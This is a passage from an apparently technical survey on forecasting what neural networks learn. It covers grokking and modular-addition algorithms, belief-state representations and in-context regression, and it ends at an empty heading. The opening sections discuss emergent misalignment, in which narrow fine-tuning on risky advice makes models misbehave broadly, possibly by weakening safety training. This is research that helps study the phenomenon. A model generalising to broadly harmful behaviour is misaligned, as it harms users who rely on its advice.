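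Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why fine-tuning finds the general solution when a narrow one would also fit the training data. They compared the two solutions by the size of the change to the weights (the parameter norm), by loss and by stability. Summarizing this work in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) say that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution achieves a low loss with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps its low loss when the weights are disturbed. Both properties appeared earlier as measures of simplicity, efficiency in the preference for small norms and stability in the large volumes of flat solutions.

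The comparison came after the result it explains, Betley and colleagues' discovery of the general solution. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected, so no accepted measure of simplicity had led those experts to predict it. The explanation is more credible because small norm and stability are standard measures that weren't invented for this case. But if the outcome had been different, researchers might have looked at other measures. To make a proper forecast, researchers would compare the norms of the narrow and general solutions for a new dataset and predict which one ordinary fine-tuning would produce before anyone ran it.

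If the general solution also fits the training examples better for a given amount of change, part of its advantage comes from the loss rather than from simplicity bias.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with five schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, hoping one would lead to a different minimum. No run clearly behaved better in general while reaching an equal or lower training loss. The amount of broad misbehaviour depended mostly on how well the model had learned the bad advice. This suggests low path dependence, in contrast to the BERT runs. However, every run started from the same model, and the researchers tried only a few kinds of schedule.

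The starting model matters because fine-tuning does not begin from random weights. A change that affects many kinds of answer could be small in a model that already represents harmful advice as a single category, but large in one that doesn't. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier training makes some rules easier to learn by building part of their structure into the weights. The general solution may therefore be simple only relative to what the model learned before, and nobody could have predicted this from the architecture alone.

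Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the starting model matters. They used its internal activity on a set of test questions before fine-tuning to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model behaved on each question. However, they fitted the predictor to the scores of models that had already been fine-tuned, so the forecast did not rely entirely on information available before training.

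### What changes inside the fine-tuned model

The comparison of norms shows that a broad change in behaviour can take a smaller change in the weights than a narrow one. Several mechanisms could produce this. Fine-tuning might strengthen a general tendency to give harmful answers, or make the model imitate a malicious character like those in its original training data. It might also weaken the effects of safety training, so that older behaviour returns. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, even fine-tuning on the most popular answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, although the least popular answers caused more. A model is very unlikely to have learned malice from good chemistry answers, so weakened safety training may well be part of the explanation.

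Measurements of the models' internal activity narrow the possibilities a little. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed this activity in moderately to highly similar directions on training questions and on unrelated test questions. This fits the idea that a single broad change affects both kinds of question. But either strengthening a harmful tendency or weakening a safeguard could produce such a change, and neither would require the model to have a goal or plan how to achieve it.

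## How networks add: small transformers and language models opened up

Testing a prediction about which algorithm a network will learn requires a task for which someone has worked out what trained networks do. Researchers have studied modular addition most closely, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. A network can either memorize the answers or learn a rule that produces them, and researchers can test the network on all p² pairs of inputs.

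In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

### Adding with waves

The network turns numbers into waves and adds them by trigonometry:

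1. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency of the wave. This arranges the p numbers around a circle.
2. It multiplies the waves for a and b and combines the products, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). A cosine is highest at zero and at every full turn, so the score peaks where c is a + b mod p.
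4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, with k = 1. Then w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The waves for 3 are cos(3w) = −0.901 and sin(3w) = 0.434, and those for 5 are cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975. Combining the products gives cos(8w) = 0.623 and sin(8w) = 0.782. These are also the cosine and sine of w itself, because 8 and 1 are the same point on the circle. The scores are as follows:

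| Candidate answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but with a lead of only 0.38 over the closest candidate. All three together put it 3.5 ahead of every other candidate. With p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies.

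A network could contain waves without using them, so Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in the hidden layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Networks with other depths and other primes gave broadly similar results. These results are unusually strong evidence about an algorithm, but they come entirely from inspecting trained networks.

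### Memorizing first

The transformer did not use this method at first. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs started low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Power and colleagues, who discovered such late jumps, called them grokking.

Nanda and colleagues also examined the network earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes it memorized, and deleting the five frequencies made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, deleting them hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network was already starting to rely on waves even though its accuracy on new pairs had not changed. Weight decay then removed what remained of the memorized solution, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only at that stage. This gradual progress is evidence against Millidge's earlier suggestion that SGD moves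 randomly among solutions with perfect training accuracy until it finds a general one.

The researchers needed the five frequencies to make these measurements, and they had read them off the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as typical of such progress measures. Nanda and colleagues say they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

### Circuit efficiency

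In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of why the general solution wins, and this theory did produce forecasts. It starts from the fact that a network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Higher confidence takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. They call an internal mechanism, or circuit, efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Training should gradually shift weight from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones. Grokking then occurs if the efficient circuit generalizes but takes longer to learn than memorization does.

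Memorizing another pair requires additional weight, but the wave method already gives the right answer for it. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets and waves on large ones, with a critical size in between. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers adding modulo 113:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| As the training set grows, memorizing needs larger weights for the same confidence, while the wave method does not | Confirmed in networks that used only one of the two methods |
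| A network that has already generalized will go back to memorizing if training continues on a set well below the critical size ("ungrokking") | Confirmed, with a sharp drop in accuracy on new pairs |
| The accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of the weight decay | Confirmed, with nearly identical curves |
| Near the critical size, a network may make a late jump to middling accuracy ("semi-grokking") | At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way |

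The researchers knew of no earlier reports of ungrokking or semi-grokking. Ungrokking is the more impressive success because the theory required it, and they reproduced it on several other tasks. Semi-grokking was only one of the outcomes the theory allowed, since training might instead have settled entirely on one circuit. The 200 runs used training sets slightly above the estimated critical size, where random variation between runs was most likely to leave the two circuits evenly matched.

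These forecasts concern which of two known mechanisms will dominate as the amount of data changes. As in Marty and colleagues' two-part code, the outcome depends on how a fixed term compares with one that grows with every example. The theory does not predict the critical dataset size or that the general solution will consist of waves, and it does not explain why the wave method takes longer to learn. It also depends on weight decay, although grokking sometimes occurs without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a bias with a similar effect, which would make their account incomplete but not wrong.

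### Deriving the waves

The wave method surprised researchers when it was found, but they have since derived much of it. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Squaring is useful because

(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y),

so a neuron that receives a wave in a and a wave in b automatically produces a wave in a + b. It also produces unwanted waves. Gromov gives each neuron's two input waves random offsets and sets the offset of its output wave to their sum. The wanted waves then line up across neurons, while the others largely cancel. Trained networks satisfied the same relation approximately, even under plain gradient descent with no weight penalty.

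Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) explain why training finds such weights. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, they derive the weights from the preference for wide margins described earlier. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the wave's strengths in the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer. The limit on weight size caps the sum of the squares of these strengths. If a neuron uses one frequency, with all three strengths equal to 1, it contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it splits the same total equally between two frequencies, every strength falls to 0.71 and the contribution is 2 × 0.35, or about 0.71. Each neuron therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency.

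The network as a whole needs all (p − 1)/2 frequencies to reach the widest margin, because every wrong answer must then be equally far behind the right one, as in the last column of the table for p = 7, and no smaller set of frequencies achieves this. Morwani and colleagues prove that every solution with the widest margin has this form, although other solutions fit the data perfectly without using sparse waves. The same technique applies to computing the parity of k bits hidden among n. If the network's neurons raise their input to the power k, then at the widest margin each active neuron gives equal weight to the k relevant bits and none to the rest.

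Few derivations of learned weights are as detailed as this one, but it applies only under narrow conditions: neurons that square their input, training on every pair, and a penalty based on the cube of each neuron's norm rather than ordinary weight decay. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's wave power instead of all of it. The theorem's second conclusion also fails for the transformer that prompted the work, which used five frequencies instead of 56.

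More recent derivations follow the course of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the frequencies inside each neuron compete. All start at random strengths, and the one with the greatest strength and the best-aligned offsets grows faster than the others until it dominates. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. A different random start would assign the frequencies differently but lead to the same overall method.

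He and colleagues assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights, whereas Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data. If a is 3, the correct answers are the values of b shifted three places around the circle, and each other value of a gives a different shift. Shifting a wave around the circle changes only its offset. When the weights are small, the main part of the gradient consists of such shifts, so it treats each frequency separately.

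Within one frequency, each of the three strengths grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it. In the simplest case, where the three are equal and aligned, the strength x follows

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where C depends on the data and λ here is the rate of weight decay. The strength grows only if it starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, a wave that starts at 0.02 grows, while one that starts at 0.005 dies out. Weight decay thus acts as a filter on neurons. In a small test with p = 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and a simulation of the simplified equations from the same starting weights predicted it correctly for 93% of them. Guessing among three frequencies would be right a third of the time.

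Wang and colleagues also used the derivation to predict what a network would learn on a different task, exclusive-or on six-bit numbers, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they differ. Here the parities of subsets of the six bits, written as +1 and −1, take the place of waves. Neurons in the trained network did come to concentrate on these patterns. The prediction uses only the training data and the architecture. It is not entirely new, since Morwani and colleagues had already extended their theorem to other operations of this kind, including exclusive-or, but the agreement between two different derivations gives it some support. The derivation relies on the squared term in a neuron's response to small inputs. The tanh activation lacks this term, and tanh networks generalized very poorly on modular addition.

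These derivations depend on the symmetry of the task. Most of the p^(p²) possible tables of answers have no pattern, and networks fail to learn even some short formulas. Gromov reports that networks failed to generalize on n³ + nm² + m even when trained on more than 90% of the table, and says it is unclear how to predict which functions an architecture will learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives explicit weights for multiplication and for sums of many terms, and proposes a classification of the polynomials that networks with one hidden layer can learn. This classification is a hypothesis about the question Gromov left open.

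### Clock and Pizza

Even if the waves are predictable, networks can use them in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza. Both methods place the two inputs as points on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying waves, while the Pizza begins by taking the midpoint between the points.

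With p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint for 3 and 5 is at (−0.56, −0.27), and the midpoint for 0 and 1 is at (0.81, 0.39). Both pairs add up to 1 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre of the circle, on opposite sides. Each of the seven possible answers has its own line, which contains the midpoints of all pairs with that sum. The method works badly when the two inputs are almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and it is hard to tell which line it is on. Other frequencies have to make up for this.

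The method a network learns depends on its architecture. When Zhong and colleagues varied a network's width and the strength of its attention, the learned method switched sharply from one to the other. Networks much like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied tended to learn the Pizza, often in several imperfect copies, and a single network could contain both methods. A network with fixed, uniform attention can only average its inputs at that stage, which makes the midpoint readily available. Comparing the simplicity of the two algorithms on paper would have given no basis for predicting a switch.

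### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

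Similarly, a neuron that follows a wave is active for a set of answers spread around the circle. Neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets, which overlap most strongly at the right answer. When p is prime, the answers can't be divided into equal groups, so the sets are only approximate. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in ordinary feed-forward networks, at several depths.

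Their account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. They prove that m frequencies chosen at random are enough, with probability at least ρ, to give the right answer a lead of more than a fraction δ of its own score over every other answer, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a lead of a tenth and a probability of one half, four frequencies are enough for n = 113 and eight for n = 10,000. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that converts each symbol into numbers) used all n/2 or so, as Morwani and colleagues' theorem says. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduced the number greatly, which explains why the theorem was wrong about the transformer.

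The unification works partly because it leaves out the steps that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to versions of breadth-first search that store their data differently. It is reasonable to count them as one algorithm on that basis, and training on this task is then quite predictable. But the same networks look varied at a more detailed level of description, so a forecaster has to choose the level in advance.

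A similar dispute concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can be performed in sequence, such as the ways of reordering five objects. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn to combine operations in any group by the same method. The network represents each operation a as a matrix R(a), multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the correct combination. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case of this method.

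Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different method. McCracken and colleagues regard this finding as refuting the claim of universality. The method relies on cosets, which are sets such as "all reorderings that move the first object to third place". If b moves the first object to second place, and a moves whatever is in second place to third, then b followed by a belongs to this set. A network can narrow down the answer by tracking such sets, without multiplying matrices.

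Careful researchers could disagree here because the same weights can support either reading. A pattern that is 1 on this coset and 0 elsewhere is also an entry in the matrix that describes the reordering. Morwani and colleagues prove that, for suitable groups, each neuron in a network with the widest margin uses only one type of matrix. This result predicts the components that both accounts share, but not how the network uses them.

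### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from text that is mostly about other things, and researchers have described their methods in three ways. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in several models and found a fairly small set that was important for arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. The right answer gets the highest score because many of these weak rules support it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a robust algorithm and memorization.

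Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, while others trace circles with periods such as 10 and 100. They argue that the models use a version of the Clock to combine the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. To support this, they altered the helix inside the models and observed the effects on the answers.

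Lindsey and colleagues, also in 2025, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total, and another works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the total ends in 5. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, and any estimate off by less than 5 leads to the same answer. When asked how it reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1.

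These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, and a circle with period 10 holds exactly the information required. The helix's steadily increasing coordinate could supply the rough estimate. A neuron that reads the helix along one direction might respond to all numbers in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and someone studying that neuron alone would reasonably call it a heuristic. Combining a rough size with a last digit also resembles the overlapping sets in McCracken and colleagues' account.

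Researchers still disagree about whether something coordinates the rules. If the helix does, models should add about equally well throughout the range it covers, and moving one number along it should shift the answer by the corresponding amount. If the rules are independent, models would be more likely to add poorly where training examples were rare.

None of the three accounts describes column-by-column addition with carrying, which is a short program. The wave method in small networks is also longer than the direct program for modular addition, (a + b) % p. If "simplest" means shortest in an ordinary programming language, training does not find the simplest algorithm in any of these cases.

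Defenders of simplicity bias can again reply that simplicity should be judged relative to the architecture. Carrying takes sequential steps, whereas parallel paths need few layers, and a network that receives numbers as unordered symbols has no built-in operation for adding them. The wave method also does well on measures that apply to weights, such as margin and efficiency. This reply is plausible for small networks, where researchers have calculated or measured those quantities. Supporting it for language models would require comparing the complexity of carrying with that of the parallel paths inside the same architecture, perhaps by estimating a learning coefficient for each.

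## Inner representations predicted in advance: belief states and in-context regression

Researchers found the wave method by examining the internals of trained networks, and derived it only afterwards. For two other kinds of task, researchers predicted part of a network's inner structure before looking for it. In both cases they had written the program that generated the training data, so they could work out the best possible predictions and ask what a network would have to represent to make them.

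### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates sequences of symbols. It is always in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and either stays in that state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best hold a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state.

Bayes' rule tells the observer how to revise the belief. Suppose the hidden state never changes, state A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, state B emits a 1 with probability 0.2, and both are equally likely at the start. After a 1, the probability of A is

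(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

A second 1 would raise the probability of A from 0.82 to 0.95, while a 0 would lower it to 0.36. Under the current belief, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

If the state can change, the observer also has to account for those changes. Let b be the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T(x) be the table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x while moving from the first to the second. The new belief is bT(x) divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add to one.

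A good predictor needs its whole belief about where a process is, even if its only task is to guess the next symbol. For example, a process might endlessly repeat a 0, a 1 and a random bit, with two observers joining at unknown points. An observer who has seen 01 knows that the random bit comes next. For one who has seen 10, the process is equally likely to be at either of two points, one followed by a 0 and the other by a 1. Both observers therefore give a 1 a probability of one half. But if the next symbol is a 0, the first observer has seen 010 and can be certain of another 0, while the second has seen 100 and can be certain of a 1. A predictor that had merged the two beliefs because they gave the same forecast could not make both of these predictions.

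Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, inferred from this that transformers trained on such sequences should contain the beliefs. The underlying theorem covers recurrent networks, which must carry all the information they use forward in one memory. Transformers can look back at earlier symbols, so for them the claim was a hypothesis.

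### The predicted fractal

Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols, a, b and c. A belief is then three numbers that add to one, which one can draw as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Suppose each state persists with probability 0.7, moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, and on arrival emits its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The beliefs after a few symbols are as follows:

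| Symbols seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| aa | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ab | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ba | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Each symbol squeezes the triangle towards one corner, so the points an observer can reach form three shrunken, distorted copies of the whole pattern. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process alone.

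They then trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream (the running record that each layer reads and adds to) for every possible input. Linear regression found the weighted sums of these 64 numbers that came closest to the three true probabilities. Plotting the sums reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical error was around 0.02. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not find fractals in arbitrary data.

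Mess3 is a less demanding test than the picture suggests, because its next-symbol probabilities are just a copy of the belief, shrunk to about a fifth of the size with the settings above. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must therefore hold that information close to its output. A second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, avoids this problem because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations of different beliefs with the distances between the beliefs themselves, and found an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95. Distances between next-symbol forecasts gave only 0.31. This suggests that the network represented differences between beliefs even when they did not yet affect the next-symbol forecast.

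For this process, however, the regression failed on each layer individually and worked only on all of them joined together. The theory allows this, but it does not specify how a network will divide the belief among its layers or imply that a linear readout will work. A later transformer with hand-chosen weights predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so optimal prediction does not explain why training produced a linear representation.

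### How attention bends the geometry

Bayesian updating proceeds one symbol at a time, because each belief depends on the one before. An attention head processes all positions at once and can only add up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 update beliefs under this restriction. After the attention step, the activity formed a fractal with a different shape from that of the correct beliefs, and the feed-forward step then warped it into the correct shape.

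Their formula for the intermediate shape starts from the belief before any symbols are observed. For each symbol so far, it adds the change that symbol would cause if it were the only one observed. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the change due to a symbol n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. For x = 0.15, the factors are 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on, and the attention weights in the trained network fell off in the same way. Adding the changes separately counts overlapping evidence twice. After a long run of a's, for instance, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.93, whereas the exact belief is 0.82.

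Piotrowski and colleagues proposed the formula after noticing how the attention weights decayed, so part of this was hindsight. But the formula also has a testable implication. When x is greater than ⅓, 1 − 3x is negative, so the influence of a symbol should switch sign with every step into the past. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should be unable to produce this pattern, but two heads with opposite effects should be able to. In their tests, transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head produced the expected pattern.

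This comes close to a forecast of the fourth grade, which is about an algorithm. It follows from the data source and the architecture, without assuming anything about simplicity. The formula fits best when each state emits its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and the mismatch grows outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues don't explain why gradient descent arrives at this circuit or fully describe the feed-forward step.

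Simplicity may matter more when a sequence depends on several hidden processes. Two independent processes with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief takes eight numbers, while two separate beliefs take four in total. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends earlier work on non-interacting processes to a pair in which each process influences the other. A linear readout recovered the belief about each process with an R² of at least 0.992 after 50,000 training steps. However, a linear readout could also recover these beliefs from a joint belief, because each separate belief is a linear function of it. Showing that the network uses the shorter representation would also require checking how many dimensions its activity occupies.

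### A gradient step inside one layer

In-context learning is a network's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers often study it with linear regression. Each prompt lists inputs x₁, x₂, … with outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new input x. The network has to predict the output for x. The coefficients w change from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

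A single attention layer can do this by taking one step of gradient descent. The average squared error on n examples, halved for convenience, is

(1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, a step of size s gives w = (s/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new input is therefore

w·x = (s/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention layer gives each example a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, gives the new input a query q, and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention first converts the matches into positive weights that add to one. Linear attention skips that conversion and computes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x and the values are (s/n)yᵢ, this sum is exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

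Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and the step size is 0.3. One step gives w = 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, while the correct answer is 6. A second layer can take another step if the first has also subtracted the predicted output from each example's output, leaving 0.5 and 1. That step raises w to 1.875 and the prediction to about 5.6.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues gave such a construction for linear attention. A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma later supplied a reason for training to find them, by proving that one gradient step is the best that a single layer of linear attention can do on this kind of task. One can even calculate the step size in advance. If the inputs and coefficients are standard Gaussian with d dimensions and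 the noise has variance σ², the average error is lowest at

s = n / (n + d + 1 + σ²).

For sixteen examples, eight dimensions and a noise variance of 0.125, this is about 0.64. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers went somewhat beyond plain gradient descent by making simple use of the statistics of the inputs in the prompt, which speeds up the descent substantially.

Optimality has to be relative to the architecture for this forecast to work. The best predictor overall for these prompts is ridge regression, which solves for w exactly with a small penalty on large coefficients:

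w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the inputs and outputs of the examples. One layer of linear attention cannot compute the inverse. With the numbers above, a single step removes only about 64% of the squared error that comes from not knowing w.

A layer that takes one gradient step on an error, starting from zero, fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer poorly. The step amounts to a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, so the layer does not compare candidate solutions and need not represent the error it reduces. A stack of layers that repeats the step fits the definition better.

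### Memorizing tasks or solving new ones

In those derivations, every prompt comes with new coefficients. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues instead trained transformers on a fixed set of M tasks, each with its own coefficients w. Two strategies are sensible in this setting. A memorizing predictor stores the M tasks and averages their coefficients, weighting each task by how well it explains the examples in the prompt. A generalizing predictor uses ridge regression and ignores which tasks occurred in training.

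The two predictors give different answers on a new task. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 1, and a prompt contains ten examples with x = 1 and y = 5. The memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 3, the closest slope in training, while ridge regression estimates 50/11, or about 4.5.

For every finite M, the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected error on the training tasks, so a network that only minimized its training loss would always memorize. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers memorize when M is small, but behave like ridge regression once M passes a threshold. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), using a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the memorizing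 predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 were in between.

With 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialized, so the general solution was transient. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula, which favours a simple solution with a slightly higher loss until enough data has accumulated. On this account, ridge regression has a fixed complexity, while the complexity of the memorizing solution grows with M. Their estimates of the learning coefficient partly agree with this explanation. The coefficient of the memorizing networks rose with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where transience began. Contrary to their expectations, it stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks memorized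 incompletely.

The formula also implies that ridge regression should eventually be replaced, because its loss is higher for every finite M, but this never happened above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, such as too little training, too little capacity, or gradient descent not following the Bayesian formula closely enough, but they could not decide between them.

### Trading loss against complexity

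Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into numerical predictions. They studied regression and two other tasks. One was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each type, and the other was to label an item by matching it to examples. For each task they wrote down a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, and treated the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The weight on memorizing comes from its log odds,

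γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are their description lengths in bits, which the researchers estimated by compressing a short Python program for each predictor together with any data it needs. The memorizing program needs the full list of tasks, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The trade-off resembles the one in the two-part code.

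The remaining three numbers have to come from trained networks. The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each further step, β adjusts how steeply the penalty rises with length, and γ sets the scale of the loss term. To see how they interact, take the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, a generalizing program of 4,000 bits, and a memorizing program of the same length plus 256 bits per task. The two predictors are then equally favoured at these points in training:

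| Training tasks | Length of memorizing program | Advantage in loss from memorizing | Steps until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,096 bits | 0.10 | about 34,000 |
| 64 | 20,384 bits | 0.07 | about 620,000 |
| 256 | 69,536 bits | 0.05 | about 7.7 million |

A run of 100,000 steps would end in memorization with 16 tasks and in generalization with the other two task counts. The apparent threshold in the number of tasks may therefore only reflect when training stopped.

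Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers separately for each combination of task type, input dimension, prompt length and network width, using 80% of the pairs of task count and training step and keeping the rest for testing. Each fit covered eleven training runs. Across 72 fits, the formula's predictions matched the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The formula also implies that the time until memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and this happened in the urn experiments. In the two longest of those experiments, which ran for up to ten million steps, memorization advanced more slowly than the formula implied.

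Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their runs, such networks moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but faster towards the memorizing one. They expect every network they examined would eventually memorize. For regression with many tasks this is an extrapolation, and with a constant learning rate the networks tended to level off before they fully memorized.

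The fit is impressive for three parameters, but it depends less on the description lengths than the formula suggests. Without β, the penalty for complexity was far too severe, so the usual assumption that each extra bit halves a solution's probability fails here. The best value of β also fell as the feed-forward layers became wider, so wider networks had a weaker bias against complexity. In three of the classification settings, networks memorized small sets of items although the two programs had similar compressed lengths. To get a good fit, the researchers multiplied the length of the generalizing program by five in those settings alone. They argue that copying a label from the prompt is harder for a transformer than the short Python code for it implies. They say that a measure of complexity specific to the architecture would be better, and the learning coefficient is a candidate.

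The formula predicts outputs, so it belongs to the second grade of prediction. A network that matches ridge regression might take repeated gradient steps or solve the equations in some other way, and the formula predicts the same outputs in either case.

### Optimal prediction without simplicity

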